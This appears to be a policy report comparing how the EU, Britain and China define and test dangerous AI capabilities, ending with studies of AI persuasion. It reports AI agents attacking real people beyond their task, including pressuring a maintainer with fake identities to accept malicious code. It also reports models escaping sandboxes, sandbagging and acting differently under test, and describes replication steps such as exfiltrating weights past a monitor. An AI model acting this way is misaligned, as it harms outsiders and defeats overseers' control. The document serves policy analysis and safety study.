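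The official's reading makes sense as policy, since an attack does the same damage whether or not the model is for sale, but its legal basis is weaker because an escape from a laboratory is not a usual way to place a product on the market. The code partly supports the Commission, because its signatories, including both companies, agreed to assess and reduce risks throughout development. But they only have to send the office a report on a model before placing it on the market, so a company could use an unreleased model for its own research for a long time without filing one.

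In December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument succeeds, the Act will cover some of the internal work that both the June 2026 order and the code's reporting rules leave out.

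## Britain's AI Security Institute

No British statute defines dangerous AI capabilities. The closest thing to an official list is the research programme of the AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's testing body. AISI can add subjects to the programme without waiting for Parliament, but it can't force developers to hand over models or to act on test results.

The institute grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan, the country's AI minister, calls it the first body of its kind in the world. By October 2026 the institute had more than a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

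### Six research areas

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, which dates from May 2025, lists six kinds of risk:

- **Cyber misuse** is the use of AI to attack computer systems. AISI had built more than 80 automated tests for it. Human experts also probe models by hand, because automated tests often miss the most a model can do.
- **Dual-use science** covers models whose scientific skill could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The agenda gives no details of this work.
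- **Criminal misuse** covers crimes such as embezzlement. AISI sends models many rewordings of criminal requests and counts how often they give substantial help.
- **Autonomous systems** covers AI that escalates out of control or does harm without meaningful human oversight.
- **Human influence** covers manipulation, persuasion and deception of people.
- **Societal resilience** covers risks that emerge as AI spreads through the economy and society.

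Shevlane and colleagues left that last kind of risk off their 2023 list. AISI studies it using methods other than model tests. For example, it surveyed 2,028 people in Britain and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year.

The agenda doesn't name nuclear or radiological weapons. It also has no separate heading for automated AI research, though AISI tests for it as part of its work on autonomy.

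When choosing subjects, the institute considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced models make it much worse, and whether a government body is the best one to work on solutions. A serious risk could therefore rank low because universities or companies are better placed to deal with it.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes some results on dual-use science. In one study, people without scientific training wrote instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the other group would have. Unlike DualChem's accuracy scores, this measures uplift directly,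 although writing feasible instructions is easier than carrying them out.

### How the list changed

According to AISI's dated list of posts, the institute's first published results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities, the ability to act as an agent, and the strength of safeguards. Research on human influence followed that September.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* attributes the new name to a focus on serious risks with security implications. Discrimination came off the compulsory list in the EU's code a month later, but only after consultation on earlier drafts, whereas Britain made its change in a single announcement.

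The institute's remit is broader than its new name suggests. In July 2025 AISI described a new societal resilience team, whose concerns included chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm and AI tools that undermined learning in schools. It was also recruiting a head for its work on criminal misuse. The May agenda had mentioned AI-generated child sexual abuse material as a possible subject, and by December AISI had published its approach to it. In February 2026 it reported on a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity.

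AISI's recent work also covers specialised biology models, which the American state laws leave out. In October 2026 AISI published tests of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection. A second study examined removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. This worked as a safeguard, but fine-tuning might undo it.

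### Measuring self-replication

RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in spring 2025, is good evidence that parts of AI autonomy can be tested. This weakens the argument that autonomy should be left off a list of dangerous capabilities because nobody knows how to test for it.

The benchmark divides self-replication into four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new computers, and keeping it running there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider. In another task, the model has to copy out weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second language model detecting it. The research agenda lists 50 tasks and the Trends Report lists 20 evaluations, presumably because some evaluations contain several tasks.

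On 11 of those 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and stay running.

To replicate in a real attempt, a model would have to pass all four stages. Suppose it passed each stage 60% of the time, and success at one stage had no effect on the next. It would then complete about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). If it could try 20 times unnoticed, it would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, so the danger depends heavily on whether anyone notices the failed attempts. AISI warns that its tasks are simpler than the real actions, and in 2025 it judged that models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions.

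RepliBench also measures only what models can do when asked. In December 2025 the institute had no evidence of a model trying to replicate itself unprompted.

All such scores would be too low if models failed on purpose. AISI found that some models could do this when told to, a behaviour called sandbagging. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging without being told to. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The monitor checks a model's written reasoning, so it could miss a model that sandbags without writing about it.

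### Longer tasks and AI research

AISI measures long-horizon work by how long a task would take a human expert. The Trends Report's main results on autonomy and hacking are these:

| Ability | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps towards self-replication (11 evaluations) | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
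| Length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |

The length of cyber tasks that AI models could complete was doubling about every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. Results published in May 2026 put the doubling time since late 2024 at five months, or a factor of 5.3 a year, and the newest models were well above that trend, as Narayan told Parliament.

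The 2026 figures use a stricter standard, which requires a model to succeed 80% of the time instead of half. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 meets this standard on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Because the standards differ, this figure does not indicate a decline from the hour in the table.

Each model could also use at most 2.5 million tokens per task, a limit that AISI says leads to underestimates of what frontier models can do. In later work, raising such limits changed both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A law that set its threshold by task length would also have to specify the success rate and token limit, or two testers could disagree about whether it covered a model.

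Models also became able to finish whole simulated attacks. In the 2025 results for one simulated network, they increasingly completed the easiest of the first three steps but rarely the next two. By spring 2026, two models had completed every step of one of the institute's attack simulations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to do so.

There is less public evidence on automated AI research. AISI gives models simplified research tasks, and the Trends Report includes them in a chart of autonomy skills but discusses self-replication in far more detail. AISI also paid Epoch AI in 2024 to interview researchers about how far AI might automate their work, and in April 2026 it reported on tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Those tests concern whether a laboratory could trust a model with its research, not how much of the research the model could do.

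### Nineteen unauthorised actions

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, asking each to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure their full capabilities. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

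In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the number of runs involved is a better measure of how often agents acted without authorisation. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the Mythos 5 figure.

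AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not broken out of containment, unlike the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The exercise was meant to measure hacking skill, but it exposed a failure of propensity, in which the agents chose targets that nobody had given them. Skill doesn't explain this, because opening fake accounts and pestering a volunteer takes little technical ability, and a far better hacker could have stayed inside the simulated network. The test exposed the failure because it combined a hard goal with a way to reach outsiders, and nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also pursued targets they hadn't been given in some runs where they had what they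 needed to solve the task properly.

The models may have thought the people were part of the simulation. To investigate, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a closed environment in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but its reasons did not hold up. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the model's summary of its own progress to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

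This makes an honest mistake a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule one out. The follow-up was itself a simulation, so a model that suspected this was right, even if its stated reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as evidence of misalignment anyway. That is sensible, because a model that can convince itself that any target is fake is unsafe around real ones. The team found similar results in models from other companies.

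Narayan told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and those at the American companies. He is probably right, though containment does not change a model's propensity to misbehave. AISI also had some warning. A week before it discovered the incident, it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, meaning that models went beyond the scope of their tasks or broke the rules. It later admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

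### The case for and against an adjustable remit

AISI responded to the incident faster than a legislature could have. On September 28, two months after discovering the incident, the institute published a simulated test for unauthorised attacks of the same kind. GPT-6 Astra attacked more often in the test than earlier OpenAI models did. The test let AISI compare the propensity of different models without anyone having to amend a definition first, whereas adding a fifth specified risk to the EU's code would normally have to wait for the next review.

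A flexible programme also lets testers investigate unexpected behaviour. During the July exercise, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Testers limited to a fixed list of hacking skills might have recorded only whether each agent found the data. AISI was already testing for self-replication and sandbagging in 2025, the year the American centre received a new remit to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks.

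The institute's remit can shrink as easily as it can grow, as the announcement about bias showed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn that the institute's access to unreleased models depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests and has been under threat. A company that dislikes a new line of research can decline to take part.

AISI has not published, for any capability, the level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Developers set their own limits and judge whether they meet them. The Trends Report doesn't name the models in its results, including the two that passed 60% on the self-replication tests. AISI does name models in many of its posts on hacking, which makes those results more useful to a bank or hospital deciding what to guard against.

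The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached similar conclusions in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, starting with undefined harms and the lack of legal powers to obtain models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee would have ministers decide which risks are acceptable, AISI supply the evidence, and a separate regulator enforce the limits, with powers to pause risky training and block releases.

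Developers now let AISI test models with safety filters off. They might be more guarded if the same staff could penalise them, which is a practical reason to keep the regulator separate from AISI. The regulator would still need its own power to require access, because otherwise the new system would depend on developers' goodwill, as the current one does.

### No frontier AI bill yet

The government bill that would have put some of this into law had not appeared by early December 2026. Keir Starmer's Labour government had promised comprehensive AI legislation, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported in September that there was still no progress under his successor, Andy Burnham. In October, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but did not announce a bill for frontier models.

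Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced his own bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can circumvent or displace the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This definition describes loss of control on a national scale but includes no test that a developer could run beforehand. The bill also covers "precursors", which are resources that could help someone build such a system. It has no government backing, and bills of this kind rarely become law.

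A likelier route is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government will explore using the bill to address loss of control and the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. A duty on hospitals and power companies would help them prepare for a rogue agent, but it would not give AISI access to the agent's underlying model. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* notes that Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments on statutory powers for the institute.

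Automated AI research has become central to British policy without any change in the law. On November 30 Burnham told a committee of MPs that recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months. He cited the institute's view, held without certainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute's directors had briefed him in a letter, which the institute published the same day.

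Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety under Britain's presidency in 2027. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. For now, developers' cooperation is voluntary. Burnham has asked them to be open about the risks and offered them independent testing, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

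## China's safety framework and binding rules

Unlike Britain, China has had binding AI rules since 2022, mostly about online content and consumer services. Its official list of dangers, such as weapons and loss of control, is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate document that is only guidance. In *AI Policy in China*, Ng describes the country's policy as layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards.

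### The first framework

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published version 1.0 in September 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) covers these dangers, among many others:

- greatly reducing the skill that non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles;
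- designing cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- "cognitive warfare", which includes spreading fake news and using bots to shape public opinion;
- AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from people.

The first two items are so close to the 2023 US order that TC260 probably borrowed them. TC260 added missiles and left out radiological weapons. The order's third example, evading human oversight through deception, has no direct equivalent in the framework.

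Version 1.0 of the framework puts loss of control under ethical risks, alongside discrimination and changing attitudes to childbirth. It also recommends registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold", but gives no figure. It does not list emotional dependence on AI as a risk.

### What changed in versions 2.0 and 3.0

The second version of the framework came out on September 15, 2025. China's computer emergency response centre organised the drafting, and the acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei. The official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls the framework a "technical document". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly 30 risks in the framework and compares its status to that of NIST's voluntary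 risk framework in the United States.

Version 2.0 explains how a model might help a terrorist with weapons. Developers train models on broad data that may include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some systems add retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. The main technical countermeasure is to keep sensitive material out of the training data. That does little about retrieval, because a model can still find and summarise a paper that was not in that data.

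Even in training, a model can learn dangerous skills from filtered data. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that when the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's score on a hacking test fell only from 90.5% to 81%. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, so filtering may work better for knowledge about pathogens.

Version 2.0 adds a warning about loss of control: AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence before it starts to replicate and seek power. It also makes preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. A new appendix calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and the countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch works only on computers the operator controls, so it would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

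Version 2.0 adds emotional dependence. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes the passage, which describes how products built on human-like interaction can make users dependent and so shape their behaviour. The new version also covers open-weight models, because criminals could use them to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer find the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it amounts to assessing more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another.

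The other large addition is a method for grading risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on an AI system's level of intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. Scale is a poor guide to weapons risk, since a biology model with 40 users could do more harm than a shopping assistant with 40 million.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on September 14, 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface describes a jump in the automation and scale of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It also treats recursive self-improvement as a trend that AI has already begun to show, and questions whether people will be able to foresee and control its speed and direction. No American instrument in force names recursive self-improvement.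 But the framework also makes innovation in AI the "first priority", and its preface does not specify what developers should measure. Version 3.0 also has a new appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

### What the binding rules cover

| Rule | In force since | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm provisions | March 2022 | Services that select, rank or push content to users |
| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | Generated text, voices, music, images and virtual figures |
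| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Services that generate content for the public in mainland China |
| Labelling rules | September 2025 | Visible and embedded labels on AI-generated content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | A general clause on AI development and safety |
| Human-like AI measures | July 2026 | Services that offer continuing emotional interaction |

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, explains how the older rules work. Providers must file their recommendation algorithms with the regulator and carry out a security assessment if the algorithms have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The same condition applies to deep synthesis and in the generative AI measures. In practice, a company completes the process before it opens a chatbot to the public.

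The process applies to services that can influence the public, which is a kind of capability threshold. A chatbot with unremarkable capabilities but a large audience has to go through it. A company that trains a protein-design model and keeps it in its own laboratory does not, because the 2023 measures exclude research and development that the public cannot use. California's law has gaps, but it does cover frontier models that their developers use only internally.

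Sheehan and Singer conclude that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The government prioritizes social stability, and a rule written to protect it will cover a dangerous model only if many people also chat with the model.

The AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law introduced no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a briefing by Concordia AI, a safety group based in Beijing and Singapore. The briefing also covers a standards body's guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, which mention frontier risks only briefly.

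### Emotional dependence becomes law

China went from guidance on emotional dependence on AI to a binding rule within a year. The CAC published draft measures on human-like AI on December 27, 2025. Five departments issued the final text on April 10, 2026, and it took effect on July 15, according to the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

Article 2 applies the measures to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. The draft, CAC's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered any emotional interaction of this kind. Adding "continuing" makes it easier to exclude services such as a customer-service bot that apologises warmly for a late parcel. Providers could also dispute whether the word covers a general assistant that becomes a user's confidant over several months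 without being designed for that.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists content requirements, safety assessments, anti-addiction measures and stronger protection for minors and elderly users. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners, according to the title of Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, Article 13 requires providers to promptly identify risks to users and respond, and Article 19 requires them to give users an easy way to leave the service.

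*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by another group of Han Kun lawyers (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), calls this the first Chinese rule mainly concerned with "anthropomorphic inducement", or drawing people in through human-like behaviour. Most Western lists of dangerous capabilities include nothing similar. The EU's code of practice covers manipulation aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, while the Chinese measures apply to a chatbot's influence over a single lonely user.

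But the measures regulate a type of service and don't define how persuasive a model must be to count as dangerous. A model that changes voters' minds in one short conversation each would probably fall outside them, although the general content rules might still apply.

*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, by the Chinese scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), supports the measures but finds their definitions loose. It proposes distinguishing companies that run a companion service from those that only supply the technology, evaluating risk in advance, and considering a user's mental state when deciding who is vulnerable. The last proposal makes sense because a healthy 70-year-old may need less protection than a depressed 30-year-old, but a provider would have to collect very sensitive information to apply it.

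### From committee to rule

The framework matters more than its status as guidance suggests, because TC260 also writes standards. Four months after version 1.0, the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does.

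TC260 set up a separate working group on AI safety in 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group, and one vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the first meeting, on March 31, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations met in May to discuss 16 proposed national standards.

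A committee of this kind has the technical knowledge to write a usable test. Companies that helped write a standard may find it easier to follow, but they also have an interest in keeping the cost of compliance low.

China has moved furthest toward binding rules on AI agents. A policy issued by three government bodies in May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk and calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Users are to keep the final decision. The policy alone is hard to enforce because a duty to improve needs a defined level of performance. A mandatory national standard for agent safety, now in preparation, could set that level. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, says it would be the first such standard in the world.

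TC260's report on agents proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. Concordia AI found that the report concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also covers limits on autonomy and ways to intervene. Later, on September 1, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems, the kind of incident that American companies had reported in the summer.

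China addresses help with weapons, self-replication and recursive self-improvement only in guidance, and no binding rule requires developers to test new models for these capabilities before release. General criminal and security laws apply to anyone who builds a weapon. China's senior foreign ministry official for AI said in August that the country was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

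### The export controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The list includes large models, agents, chip designs and computing clusters. Public comment closed on November 15, and the announcement sets no date for the final list. In the meantime, a binding rule already requires companies to register any export of a listed technology in advance.

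ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains the item on large models. A company would need a licence to export the weights or core private technology of a model that passes any one of these thresholds:

- at least 10²⁶ training operations;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- "global leading" capability, meaning a place in the world's top 10 in public evaluations.

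The first threshold is the same figure as in the 2023 US order and California's law, and no Chinese model currently reaches it. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four Chinese models exceed the second threshold, which fits the country's industry better because its developers are short of chips and often build "mixture of experts" models. These models use only a small part of the network for each token. For example, a model with 2 trillion parameters might use 50 billion of them for each token and train on 30 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters count in the formula given earlier, so training would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the compute threshold.

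The third threshold refers to capability, but not to dangerous capability. The rankings can concern overall performance, specialised skills, number of uses, training efficiency or safety, so a model could need an export licence because it was among the ten safest in the world. A model could also drop out of scope just because rivals overtook it. Unlike Executive Order 14409, this item doesn't depend on how well a model can hack.

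Other items relate more closely to specific dangers. ChinaTalk identifies controls on cyber capabilities, agents, training data and technology for minority languages. Exame's *China propõe limitar exportação de IA* (2026) reports that the items banned outright would include agents built for defence or critical infrastructure and the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

The commerce ministry defends the controls as a way to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. A spokesperson cited attacks on critical infrastructure by "non-state actors or malicious entities", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The exemptions weaken that explanation, because a foreign criminal could still download an open model or use a closed one online. Technology already public is outside the controls, open-source exports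 would get easier treatment such as automatic licensing, and using a Chinese model through a website, app or API does not count as an export.

Protecting industrial secrets explains the draft better than safety does, and ChinaTalk views the controls on frontier models mainly in those terms. Keeping closed weights in China still has some safety value, since someone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics cautions in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) that in most cases an export control is not a ban.

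### Human control in talks with the United States

China and the United States have agreed more easily on human control of AI than on its capabilities. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". The National reports that the two governments agreed during Xi's White House visit that September to start a dialogue on AI.

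When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said "joint guardrails" were needed, and China's account repeated the phrase about human control. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found that no written statement from the talks included this.

None of these statements names a capability to test for or a limit a model must not exceed. The shared phrase may also mean different things. Sheehan and Singer observe that for the Communist Party, AI escaping human control would mean AI escaping the party's control. That gives Beijing a strong motive to take the danger seriously, but also a motive to count forbidden political output as a control failure.

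China and the United States may find it easier to reach a detailed agreement on terrorism, because neither government wants private groups to have such weapons. A Tsinghua University report, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), treats misuse of frontier AI by terrorists and organised crime as a serious risk to peace. It followed talks with the Brookings Institution in Munich, and one chapter is about whether the two countries could contain the danger.

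### The case for the approach and against it

Chinese experts defend the practice of issuing guidance first and rules later. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called version 2.0 of TC260's framework a "major leap" from preventing particular risks to keeping the technology under human control, and Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology valued it for bringing extreme risks into policy. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the state think tank CAICT, argues that industry can develop well only if it builds safety into the cycle of innovation and use. Guidance also suits a fast-moving field. TC260 has revised its framework every September, and it added recursive self-improvement to the preface of version 3.0 while American legislators were still arguing over how to define the term.

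Tse says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them. The ranking matters when only the highest-ranked risks become law. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control over very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. That judgment looks weaker after August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

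Outside critics doubt that guidance changes what companies do. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that no Chinese company had fulfilled the safety commitments it signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) concludes that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. If so, they will put most of their safety effort into content, which is what the binding rules check. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, which offers some support for this view.

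The government also has limited means of checking. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes responsibility for frontier AI as scattered among many agencies in both countries. But China's regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, which no American agency can do under the June 2026 order. To use that power against a model that can help make a pathogen, the regulator would need a test for that ability and a rule requiring developers to run it.

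## Persuasion and manipulation

The EU's code of practice and China's rules on companion chatbots each cover some forms of AI persuasion, but no US federal list of dangerous capabilities includes it. Britain's AI Security Institute has helped run two of the largest experiments on the subject. These experiments show that AI models can change people's minds, but also why legislators would struggle to define when that becomes dangerous.

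### How persuasive models are

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), had 76,977 adults in Britain talk to one of 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 (full disagreement) to 100 (full agreement), chatted with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

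On average, the models moved people 9.4 points further than the control group. A conversation with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most effective methods would move people 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start 26.5 points.

They also compared what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
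|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, apparently the same size | 3.5 points |
| Open models: a second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 replies | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 points |

These results make compute thresholds a poor way to identify persuasive models, because how a developer trains and instructs a model can matter more than its size. One small open model, trained with about 7.5 × 10²³ operations (about a thirteenth of the EU's threshold), became at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o once a second model chose its replies. The second model was a specially trained version of GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show that the small model could have done this alone. But a rule that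 counted only the small model's training compute would miss the combined system.

The small gain from personal information is also surprising, since much of the public worry about AI persuasion is about messages tailored to each voter. Models persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims.

Many of those claims were wrong. The researchers used AI to check 466,769 of them and rated 81% as accurate. They also compared a sample of the AI's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell when they made the models more persuasive. When told to argue with information, the newer GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

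False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that makes more claims in an argument will probably include more false ones, and a rule against deliberate lying would do little to prevent that.

### Elections and expert persuaders

In a companion study in *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. They ran the experiment during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

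Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results may not carry over to real campaigns, because the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In a commentary quoted there, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that the models spread inaccuracies unevenly even when told to be truthful. Voters on one side could therefore hear more false claims than voters on the other, even if nobody planned it.

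The strongest study of 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), compared models with people who persuade for a living or in competition. It ran four experiments in which models or humans tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. In the first, frontier models beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6. They also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a later experiment, models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

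The researchers coached the debaters with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. This narrowed the gap, but the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. They could remove its lead only by making it write at a human speed and length, which cut its checkable claims per conversation from 37 to about 12. This suggests that the models' advantage comes mostly from how much information they can deliver.

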